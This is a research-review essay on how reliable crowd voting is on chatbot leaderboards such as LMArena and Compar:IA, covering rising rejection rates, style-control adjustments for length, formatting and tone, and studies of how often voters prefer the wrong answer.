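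The loss could still be larger, however, if voters had been more or less guessing in the battles that turned into rejections. In that case, the remaining decisive votes should have favoured the stronger model more clearly. The trend implies that decisive votes fell from about 71 in every 100 battles to about 56 during 2024. If the missing 15 had been random guesses, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have risen to about 71%. Since it stayed at 66.5%, sensitivity would have dropped by a little over a fifth. Even under this deliberately pessimistic assumption, voters would remain well short of a ceiling on these pairs.

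The study is good evidence that voters did not get worse at choosing during 2024, but weak evidence either way about 2023. The stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that voters lost nearly half of their sensitivity within months and then regained part of it. But only 8% of the votes on unchanged pairs date from 2023, and they cover a small set of early models. All later months are also measured against May 2023, so if the stronger models did unusually well that month, every later month looks worse than it should.

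"Stronger" here means higher-rated by the same crowd. To check that this didn't produce the result, Chen and colleagues estimated ratings from alternate weeks, applied them to the votes from the other weeks, and again found almost no trend. But if most voters are too easily swayed by confident prose, that affects both the ratings and the votes. The stable share is therefore evidence that voters kept preferring the same models, but not that those models gave the better answers.

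### Which pairs the test covers

The test of relative verdicts uses only pairs whose ratings differ by at least 20 points, which excludes 391 of the 2,231 pairs and about a fifth of the decisive votes. This cutoff is sensible because a model with a 5-point lead should win only 50.7% of the time, which leaves its share almost no room to fall. But the study therefore provides little evidence about near-ties. A 66.7% share corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, while the top ten models of November 2026 are all within 26 points of each other.

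A more basic limit is that voters may judge old models as well as ever but judge new ones poorly. Someone who could tell GPT-4 from Llama 2 in 2023 can presumably still do so, even if they cannot reliably choose between long, plausible answers from two much stronger models.

Chen and colleagues compare stronger and weaker pairs, but only for rejections. The rejection rate rose by 1.63 points a month in the weakest third of pairs, 1.76 in the middle third and 1.75 in the strongest third. The overall rate was lower for the strongest pairs (14.5%) than for the weakest (20.4%). The similar trends suggest that voters were becoming more demanding about good and bad models alike. They don't show whether voters' choices between the two answers remained equally reliable for the strongest pairs, where a ceiling would appear first.

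### Prompts, servers and page changes

If prompts got harder between 2023 and 2024, old models would fail more often, and voters would reject more answers even if the voters themselves had not changed. The log contains no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language and length and whether it involves code or maths. It also has seven difficulty labels, which a language model assigned afterwards using the same criteria for every year. Adjusting for all of these lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts answered in a single turn, where difficulty has the least room to change, the trend is still 1.30 points a month.

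Hidden changes in difficulty could still matter. Chen and colleagues calculated how large they would have to be to remove the trend, assuming that hidden differences between prompts relate to the trend in the same way as the recorded ones. Under the method's usual settings, the hidden differences would need to be 36 times as influential as the recorded ones. This factor depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the prompts could explain, which nobody knows. The recorded features explain 2%. If a complete description could explain 10%, the factor would drop to 2.7.

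An unchanged model can also behave differently when a company alters its hidden instructions or length limit. Chen and colleagues checked for this by tracking answer length. Only 8 of 40 models were stable by their strict rule. Answer length barely changed for GPT-4's dated versions, but it fell by about 3% a month for Claude 3 Opus and rose by about 6% a month for Llama-3-70B. Among pairs of stable models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, a third less than the main estimate. Changes in how companies ran the models may therefore account for some of the rise, although the eight stable models also differ from the rest in other ways.

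The remaining possible explanation is the website, whose developers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, including eleven major revisions. Measured only between changes, the increase is 1.03 points a month if every change counts as a break, and 2.61 if only the major ones do. Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates range from 0.97 to 2.61 points, and only one, based on a small set of frequently repeated prompts, is statistically uncertain. The rise is therefore clear, though its exact size is uncertain.

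### Old hands and newcomers

A rejection rate can rise without any voter changing their mind. Early visitors may have been enthusiasts who liked almost everything, and later ones sceptics. Product ratings in online shops often fall over time in a similar way, because the first buyers tend to be the people most likely to enjoy the product.

On Arena, individual voters became harsher too. About 24,500 voters were active for at least a month, and they cast 29% of the votes on unchanged pairs. Compared with their own earlier votes, the rate at which they rejected both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. A much smaller group voted on the same pair of models again more than a month later, and their rejection rate rose by 2.30 points a month. That estimate is based on 11,642 votes and has a wide margin of error, roughly 1.3 points either way, but it is the closest comparison in the study because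 the voter and both models stayed the same.

Newcomers also became harsher over time. With each later month of arrival, a newcomer's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than one in May 2023. Newcomers probably arrived with higher expectations, since they can't have become harsher by voting on Arena unless they had voted before from another address.

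Chen and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge a thing against a reference built up from everything similar they have experienced. As chatbots improve, the reference rises, and a chatbot that stays the same seems to get worse. The effect appears to build slowly. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next battle, and because Arena picks the models, this comparison is close to a randomized experiment. People with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than others voting in the same month.

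The log doesn't record what other AI systems people used, so the link to better chatbots elsewhere is an inference. The average rating of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

The votes also cannot show whether voters raised their standards or began reading more closely. A programmer may have accepted code on sight in 2023, then a year later started running it and finding bugs. Both changes produce more rejections, but they have different implications for a ceiling, because a voter who checks more carefully is becoming a better judge. Closer reading should also make it easier to see which answer is better, so the flat share in 2024 somewhat favours the explanation that standards rose. A direct test would have people rate the same saved answers at different times, including some with known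 flaws.

### Why rejections matter for ratings

Chen and colleagues calculate their ratings by counting ties and rejections of both answers as half a win for each side. Under that rule, models look closer together when pickier voters choose a winner less often, even if their preferences haven't changed. If a model wins 66.5% of its decisive votes against a weaker one, its lead is 83 points when 71 of every 100 battles end decisively, but 65 points when only 56 do. On decisive votes alone, the lead would be 119 points in both cases.

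Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings should count undecided votes by replaying battles from three Arena datasets in order and predicting each result from the ratings so far. Four rating methods became 0.5 to 3% more accurate on average when they ignored draws, even though the battles being predicted still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. An undecided vote apparently contains little information about which model is better, and treating it as evidence that the models are equal makes ratings somewhat less accurate.

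Chen and colleagues also used the unchanged models to correct for rising standards. For each of 18 models with enough votes, they estimated the monthly change in rejections using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted this change from the model's own rejection rates. If rejections had risen by 10 points on a model's pairs and by 9 on everyone else's, for example, only 1 point would be left to attribute to the model itself.

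Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. After it, the average was 0.19, although three models still had a significant rise and one a significant fall. A company watching only its own model's satisfaction scores could easily have looked for a fault that didn't exist. The correction isn't perfect, because the fixed models keep receiving new prompts, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference. They also propose asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, because a single "both are bad" button doesn't let voters say which of two bad answers is better.

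LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 post that compares scores from different periods, uses a related method. It fixes the rating of the open model Mixtral-8x7B at 1114 and sets all other ratings relative to it. This keeps the scale from sliding up or down, but it doesn't prevent the gaps between models from shrinking when voters become pickier.

### Rejected answers after August 2024

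No equally careful study covers the models of 2025 and 2026, and repeating this one would be harder because Arena has changed. Since May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting. Arena then picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. LMArena found that about 30% of votes between April and July 2025 came from these later rounds, and that all of Google's Gemini models did worse when those votes counted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The same two models could therefore get a different result in 2025 than in 2024 even if the voters had not changed.

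The prompts have become harder too. LMArena classed 37% of prompts as hard in mid-2025, compared with about 20% in May 2024. Part of the rise comes from LMArena's switch to a different language model for labelling prompts, which detects more of the hard ones. Based on the accuracy figures LMArena published, the switch alone would raise the share to roughly 24%, so most of the increase is probably real.

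Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a conference talk with data from Arena, tracked how often voters chose "both are bad" in battles between top-25 models. The rate was roughly 17 to 20% before thinking models arrived, about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and about 9% in early 2026. This decline is compatible with the finding that voters became harsher, because Chen and colleagues kept the models fixed, whereas the top 25 kept improving. Rejections fall when models improve faster than people's standards rise, and that seems to have happened among the best models after 2024.

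If rising rejections had been pushing ratings closer together, the later fall in rejections should have weakened that effect by 2026, unless ties became more common. Growing pickiness among voters is therefore not a good explanation for why the leading models now score so close to one another.

Fewer rejections may not mean better answers. To reject both answers, a voter has to notice something wrong with each. If a newer model's mistakes are subtler, fewer voters will catch them, and the rejection rate will drop even if the answers are still wrong. A low rate could therefore mean either that the model is very good or that voters can no longer spot its mistakes.

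The breakdown by subject helps a little. Gostev reports that rejections in maths fell sharply from around 25 to 27%, while creative writing improved much less. People can often check a maths answer by substituting the result back into the equation or comparing it with a textbook, so the fall in maths is more likely to reflect real progress. Among about 40,000 expert prompts, rejections in quantitative subjects peaked in late 2024 and early 2025 and then dropped steeply, but rejections in medicine, finance and law hardly fell. Gostev suggests that developers may have put less effort into training models for these fields. Whatever the reason, specialists asking about them still found fault with both answers about as often as before, so they can't all have lost the ability to criticise what they read.

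Expert software prompts fall in between. Voters rejected both answers in 23.5% of these battles in the second quarter of 2024 and in 13% in the first quarter of 2026, though the improvement varied by type of software. Gostev is especially critical of game development, where models produce recognisable games with incoherent rules and little challenge. Users also now ask for more ambitious games than they did two years ago.

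Voters could also still tell models apart on hard questions in late 2025. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* found that the top 30 models were spread over 84 points on expert prompts, compared with 56 points in equally large random samples of all prompts. Rejection rates from after May 2026 will be hard to compare with these figures because Arena now counts mid-chat battles, where voters can't reject both answers. This will lower the overall rejection rate even if voters are no more satisfied.

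## How much do length, formatting and tone decide a vote?

Voters see the length, layout and friendliness of two chatbot answers before checking whether either is right, so the steady preference for the same models in Arena's 2024 votes could rest partly on presentation. Arena estimates this effect with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced in August 2024. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*), so the ratings most visitors see are already adjusted for some effects of length and formatting.

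### Four extra terms

Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each of four features: length, headings, list items and bold passages.

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the models' strengths before conversion to rating points. Each z measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and each γ, a style coefficient, measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning.

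To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales the values so that one unit is a standard deviation, the typical spread across battles. Finally, the software estimates the strengths and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable.

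The calculation can separate a model's quality from its wordiness because answer lengths vary from battle to battle. If the longer answer wins more often than the two models' ratings predict, the calculation attributes some of those wins to length. All models share the same coefficients, so the effect of length estimated across the whole site also lowers the rating of a model that is always wordy.

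LMSYS estimated the coefficients three times, with different features in the formula:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56.2% of the time when the models are equally strong. This advantage equals 43 rating points, compared with 3 to 5 for each kind of formatting. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, a 70-point lead, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control subtracts 43 points for length, leaving A with a 27-point lead.

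Lists appear to matter much more when the formula leaves out length, because answers with many list items also tend to be long. The votes therefore don't fully show whether people respond to the lists or the length.

### Quality that comes with length

Style control can also take away points that a model has earned. Suppose that an answer one standard deviation longer is also better by c units of quality on average. Voters then favour it for two reasons, and the calculation detects only their sum:

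γ = a·c + w

In this formula, a is the voters' sensitivity to quality and w is their style weight, as in the two-weight model of a vote. Even if voters don't care about length, so that w is zero, γ is positive whenever longer answers are better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make the answer both longer and more accurate. A model that writes out its steps would lose rating points for it.

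Raw ratings therefore include the full effect of length and formatting on votes, while controlled ratings exclude it. Neither is a clean measure of quality. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it looked forward to randomised trials, in which each answer's presentation would be assigned at random.

### Arena's corrections in 2024 and 2025

Controlling for all four features left ChatGPT-4o in first place but moved many of the models below it. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The drops for the two "mini" models are consistent with style having raised their rankings.

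On hard prompts, one of the same two models fell from 4th to 11th and the other from 5th to 13th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

There is no sign in LMSYS's rankings that style counted for more with voters on the hard prompts of 2024. If it had, style control should have rearranged the hard-prompt ranking more than the overall one. The 19 models that appear in both lists moved by an average of 2.7 places in the overall ranking and 2.3 on hard prompts. The comparison is rough, because models that LMSYS can't separate share a rank, and the hard category has fewer votes to separate them.

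In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the formula. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. In raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them in 54% of battles, and LMArena attributes this last result to users who ask a chatbot to roast them.

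Tone matters much less once the formula also accounts for the models' strength and the length of their answers. The largest tone coefficient is −0.043, for negative answers, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji is practically zero. These figures are averages, though, so a rare tone could still decide the few battles where it appears.

Tone is also hard to separate from quality. LMArena's example of a negative tone is an answer to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The chatbot complains about the wording of the question and then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. Anyone who voted against that answer may have been reacting to the error more than the tone.

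Controlling for tone lowered xAI's Grok 3 in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7. A friendlier tone could also have helped Grok 4.1 later tie with Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts, but nobody has tested this for that pair.

The style voters prefer also depends on the crowd. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which looks for readable patterns in seven preference datasets, finds that Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the annotators behind two other datasets dislike them. It also finds that LMArena's users tend to vote against refusals. A style coefficient estimated on one site may therefore not hold on another.

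### French voters in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government that works much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations, covering 116 models. Because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, they reconstructed the text on screen at the moment of each vote, leaving out later replies that can't have influenced it.

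The researchers measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. For variety, they slid a 50-word window along the answer and calculated the share of different words in each window. Calculating that share over the whole answer would penalise long answers, because they repeat words such as "the" more often. The windowed measure is nearly unrelated to length.

Zilinskas and colleagues' joint model combines all the features in one formula, and 127,092 battles had complete data for it. The table shows the main results for an answer that has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

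| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Equivalent in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 27 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 18 |
| Length | +8.3% | 14 |
| Headings | +6.8% | 11 |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 4 |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 3 |

Most individual votes depend on something other than length, formatting or language. A change in odds translates into a smaller change in vote share, so between two equally strong models, the answer with more bold text would win 52.6% of the votes, and the one with the more varied vocabulary 53.9%. Adding length and language to a formula that already included formatting raised the share of votes it could reproduce from 63.5% to 64.2%.

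But 18 or 27 points would be enough to reorder much of Arena's top ten. Arena's style control adjusts for length and three kinds of formatting, but not for vocabulary variety. If Arena's voters resemble the French ones, vocabulary variety could explain some of the order among the leaders. The effect would be smaller if the leading models differ less in vocabulary than 116 models of all kinds do, which they may.

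The figures for bold text and vocabulary are the most stable. The figure for bold text still fell from +27.0% alone to +19.0% alongside the other formatting features and +11.0% in the joint model, so part of its apparent effect belongs to features that accompany it. The figure for headings fell from +22.3% to +6.8%. Extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. Voters may want more when an answer is short, but probably not when it is already long.

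These percentages can't show whether length mattered less in 2026 than in 2024. LMSYS scaled its features by relative differences, and Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute ones, so the two sets of coefficients are on different scales. The French data also lack user identifiers, so a few very active voters could have more influence than the margins of error suggest.

Controlling for all the factors in the joint model moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places and Mistral Small fell 35. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose 28. Many chatbots have similar ratings, so a modest change in points can move one past dozens of others.

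The public Compar:IA leaderboard has its own, simpler style control, which has a similarly large effect. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

### Are the adjusted rankings better?

Zilinskas and colleagues caution that many readers would find a ranking with GPT-5.3 first more believable than one with Mistral Medium second because of what they already believe about the models. Other results of the same control look odd, since Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed 4th while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

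A better test is to compare the rankings with results that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues used seven outside measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should match these measures more closely than the raw one.

| Outside measure | Models compared | Raw ranking | Formatting removed | All features removed |
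|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order. Removing the effect of formatting lowered the agreement slightly on all seven measures. Removing all the features lowered it on all except a coding benchmark that covered only ten models. The margins of error for the formatting drops all include zero, and the seven measures share many of the same models, so these small drops are much weaker evidence than they seem.

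The result is still evidence against the idea that style control simply reveals the better models. Strong models may also organise their answers well, so the correction removes quality along with bias. Consistent with this, models that use more formatting have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, although those ratings come from the same votes. The benchmarks may also be a poor measure, because they test science and programming, while someone asking Compar:IA for help with a letter needs other abilities.

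Removing formatting also brought the French ranking slightly closer to Arena's in all four versions that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, but these differences too are within the margin of error. They recommend that voting sites publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two positions then shows how much its rank depends on presentation, and the site doesn't have to claim that either position is right.

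### A model tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. It appeared to rank second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported this ranking but soon corrected himself in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. The score of 1417 belonged to a different model from the one Meta had released, which Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version".

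LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. It said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was updating its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the published battles, the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which by 11 April ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (AIChief, 2025).

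heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not explicitly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the model readers could download.

The episode is the clearest public case of a company tuning a model for votes and gaining many places by it. It doesn't isolate the effect of style, because Meta may have changed more than the model's style. Later results suggest that style was at least part of the reason, since sentiment control lowered the experimental version's rank. The released version also did poorly elsewhere. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) placed it last of 13 models in raw votes on the data-labelling company's own comparison site. Style control moved it up only one place, so its plain presentation explains little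 of its low rank.

### Closer models and harder prompts

When models are closely matched, style can decide more battles even if voters give it no more weight than before. LMSYS estimated in 2024 that one standard deviation of extra length is worth 43 points, enough to overturn a 20-point lead but not a 120-point one.

In Scale AI's data on the strong models of 2025, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they interpreted the delay as careful thought. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th, Claude Opus 4 from 6th to 3rd and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st. Some of these shifts may reflect quality, since longer answers can be better.

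The French study partly tests whether voters also give style more weight when they compare strong models. Zilinskas and colleagues divided the models into three tiers by raw rating. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% in the bottom tier and 13.5% in the top tier. Extra list items helped in the bottom tier (+13.8%) but hurt slightly in the top tier (−5.4%), while headings helped a little more in the top tier. Together, the three features had about half as much influence in the top tier. However, the top tier isn't a sample of the most capable models of 2026, because it consists of the models voters like best, and GPT-5.3 was only 45th in the raw ranking.

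The case that style carries more weight comes mainly from *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which studied 30,000 battles in which users uploaded an image. It estimated style coefficients separately for each kind of request. The coefficient for length was 0.46 when users wanted a description of the image, 0.36 for creative writing, 0.20 for coding and 0.19 for homework problems. An answer one standard deviation longer had an advantage of 80 rating points on descriptions and 33 on homework.

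Users rejected both answers in 11% of the description battles and 31% of the homework battles. Chou and colleagues suspect that most models can describe a picture acceptably, and that users choose by style when both answers are good enough. A longer description may also be a better one, because it mentions more of what is in the picture.

Homework is the harder task, and length mattered less there. A style coefficient should rise when voters lose track of quality, even if the weight they give style stays the same. Suppose that weight is 0.3, and in each battle one of the two answers, at random, is right. If voters usually notice, so that correctness pulls the vote by 2 toward the right answer, the answer with the style advantage wins 53.2% of the time. The measured coefficient is then only 0.13, because correctness decides most battles. If voters hardly notice and the pull shrinks to 0.2,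 the same weight gives a measured coefficient of 0.30. The low coefficient on homework is what one would expect if users in 2024 could mostly tell right answers from wrong ones.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with a different method. It used Arena battles between Llama 3 70B and two models that score higher on standard tests, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o read pairs of answers and proposed traits on which they differed, such as formality or friendliness. Two smaller models then judged which answer in each battle had more of each trait. Predictions based on these judgements alone matched 60.6% of votes on writing and general chat and 56.0% on science and coding prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

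With a fixed list of ten traits, the gap nearly disappeared (59.5% against 58.4%). But one of those traits is logical rigour, which is closer to quality than to style, and it influenced votes on technical prompts more than any other trait did. Humour and emotional expression helped answers to writing prompts but hurt answers to technical ones.

Arena's own 2024 analysis of Llama 3 supports this. Llama's answers were friendlier and more excited than its rivals', and Arena found that it won about half or more of its battles against the top three models on easy prompts but only around 40% on the hardest. Its tone may have helped on easy prompts, but it didn't make up for weaker answers on hard ones.

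The French results for different tasks don't fit this pattern. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 28.1% on coding requests and by 15.1% on writing. The increase was also unusually large on questions about law (43.9%) and health (36.0%), where many people can't check the answer themselves. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the subjects, because the smaller groups have wide margins of error. They also sorted the tasks with keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data. Bold text may also be useful in a technical answer if it marks the line the reader needs to change.

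Bold text seems to sway voters less in longer conversations. In the joint model, extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety barely changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may rely less on visual cues by the third exchange because they have seen which model follows instructions and corrects its mistakes. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may be more careful readers from the start.

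Most of this evidence suggests that style has the most influence on open-ended requests, where neither answer is clearly wrong. Homework answers are usually easy to check, and the evidence is much less informative about prompts whose answers are not. On legal or medical questions, voters could rely on style, as they do with picture descriptions, without knowing that one of the answers is wrong.

No study appears to have directly measured, on frontier models, whether style affects votes more as prompts get harder or models get closer in ability. VisionArena and VibeCheck used models from 2024 and grouped prompts by type of task, not difficulty. Scale AI graded its prompts for difficulty and found that thinking models did better on the harder ones, but it did not report style effects by difficulty level. The French study includes models from 2026 but did not grade its prompts for difficulty.

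A voting site could settle the question by taking real battles between leading models, choosing one of the two answers at random, and adding or removing formatting without changing the words. If the effect were as large as the French estimate for bold text, the formatted answer would win 52.6% of the votes in an even match, and about 2,900 decisive votes would be enough to detect it. Showing that the effect is twice as large on hard prompts would take roughly 5,800 votes each on easy and hard prompts. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026, two years after LMSYS first proposed randomised trials.

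## How often do voters prefer the wrong answer?

Longer, better-formatted answers win more votes, but this doesn't show how often the winning answer is wrong. Measuring that requires checking votes against something more reliable, such as an expert who looks things up or a question with a known answer. Few researchers have done this, and their figures for the share of bad votes range from 9% to 52%, partly because they counted different things as bad.

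The reason for a bad vote matters too. More effort would help a voter who skims both answers and clicks at random, but not one who reads both carefully and still misses the error. A leaderboard can tolerate many careless votes, but it can't correct for errors that careful voters can't see.

### Careless and malicious votes

Suppose model A would win a share ½ + δ of its decisive votes, but a fraction r of all voters click at random. Its share becomes

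½ + (1 − r)δ

Random votes therefore shrink every lead but don't change the order. If 10% of votes are random, a 100-point lead looks like a 90-point one, and detecting it takes 23% more votes. If half were random, it would take four times as many. But when voters can't see the errors, a weaker model with better-presented answers can rank higher, and more votes only make the wrong order look more certain.

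In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) simulated careless voting by treating 55,000 published Arena votes as correct, replacing some with random votes, and recalculating the ranks of three of the 64 models. They simulated malicious voting by giving all the replacement votes to the model whose developer was cheating.

| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% votes for this model |
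|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one model up five places and another down five, as one would expect from noise. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so their ratings already rested on few votes. Malicious votes moved all three up, and collecting more votes would not correct this if the share of malicious votes stayed the same.

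This kind of cheating was feasible in 2024. A developer can recognise its own model's writing by checking the probability the model assigns to each word. Zhao, Rush and Goyal built a test that recognised 91 to 100% of the target model's answers and wrongly flagged 10 to 13% of other models' answers. In October 2024 they also had a program submit 100 prompts and votes to the live site, and Arena's bot checks didn't stop it. They had it vote "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking.

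Arena's original filter flags users whose votes differ too often from earlier votes on the same pairs of models. LMSYS tested it on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At its more cautious setting, it caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Because the filter compares users with the crowd, it can't detect a mistake that most of the crowd makes. It might also flag a specialist who repeatedly notices mistakes other voters miss.

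Reading time is a more direct sign of effort. For RSI Arena, an October 2026 study in which visitors compared models trained by AI agents, Huang and colleagues discarded votes cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers, along with others they considered noisy. This removed nearly a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. They also included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Someone clicking at random would pass about half the time, so the two failures suggest that around four of the 102 votes were random clicks. The check shows only that voters looked at the answers, and someone who can spot an off-topic reply may still miss a wrong dose in a relevant one.

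Some disagreement between voters isn't error. Zhao, Rush and Goyal recruited four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" Even with clear guidelines and unlimited time, the students' agreement on qualities such as reasoning and organisation ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study that compares voters with an expert therefore needs a second expert, to show how much two careful people disagree.

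### Experts who judged the same battles again

Chiang and colleagues included this baseline when they re-checked Arena votes with two graduate students who fact-checked the answers. Besides the battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, the students judged 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows how often each pair of raters agreed.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and student 1 | Crowd and student 2 | Student 1 and student 2 |
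|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the crowd agrees with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. But the gap is about 15 points for the Llama battles and only 1 point for the GPT-3.5 battles, where the second student agreed with the crowd more often than with the first student.

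These figures give a rough error rate if we assume that every battle has one better answer and that raters make mistakes independently. Two students who are each right with probability e then agree with probability e² + (1 − e)². Their 89.8% agreement implies that each is right about 95% of the time, and the crowd's agreement with them implies that the crowd is right about 78% of the time. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the same calculation gives 88% for the students and 87% for the crowd. Voters would then have picked the worse answer in roughly 22% of the first set of battles and 13% of the GPT-3.5 battles.

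These estimates count differences of taste as errors, which inflates them, but they also miss any error that the students and the crowd share. The students' advantage was time and a search engine, not expertise in the users' topics, so the study mostly measures errors that ordinary effort would have caught.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked votes on SciArena, whose users know more about their questions. The site works like Arena, but researchers use it to ask about the scientific literature, and both models answer from the same retrieved papers. Three of the site's developers reviewed 150 votes, 50 each. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) acceptable but ambiguous, and 12 (9.0%) wrong.

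With so few votes, the true share of wrong ones could be from about 5 to 15%. The review was also probably lenient, because each vote had a single reviewer, who was judging their own site's data and asked only whether the vote was reasonable. Accepting someone else's choice is easier than arriving at it independently. When a second expert from a closely related field voted afresh on 400 battles from the site's first phase, the two experts agreed 82% of the time, so they disagreed twice as often as the reviewers called a vote wrong. If the 17 votes that nobody could judge were all wrong, the share would be 19%.

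The 9% is also a share of all votes, including those on pairs where both answers were about equally good and no vote could be wrong. If only a third of the battles had a clearly better answer, the 12 wrong votes would be more than a quarter of the votes in those battles.

Zhao and colleagues also checked these voters by having an AI model, o4-mini, label whether each citation in an answer supported its claim. On SciArena, supporting citations made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones made it less likely (−0.154). On Search Arena, where the general public compares chatbots that search the web, voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29). Much of the difference between the two groups of voters may be effort, since anyone can open a link, though a researcher may also recognise a paper from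 its title and know that it doesn't fit.

Surge AI re-read 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, the harshest verdict on Arena so far. The company sells human evaluation of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It did not publish a full protocol, so readers don't know how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers saw the original vote first, or how they handled ties.

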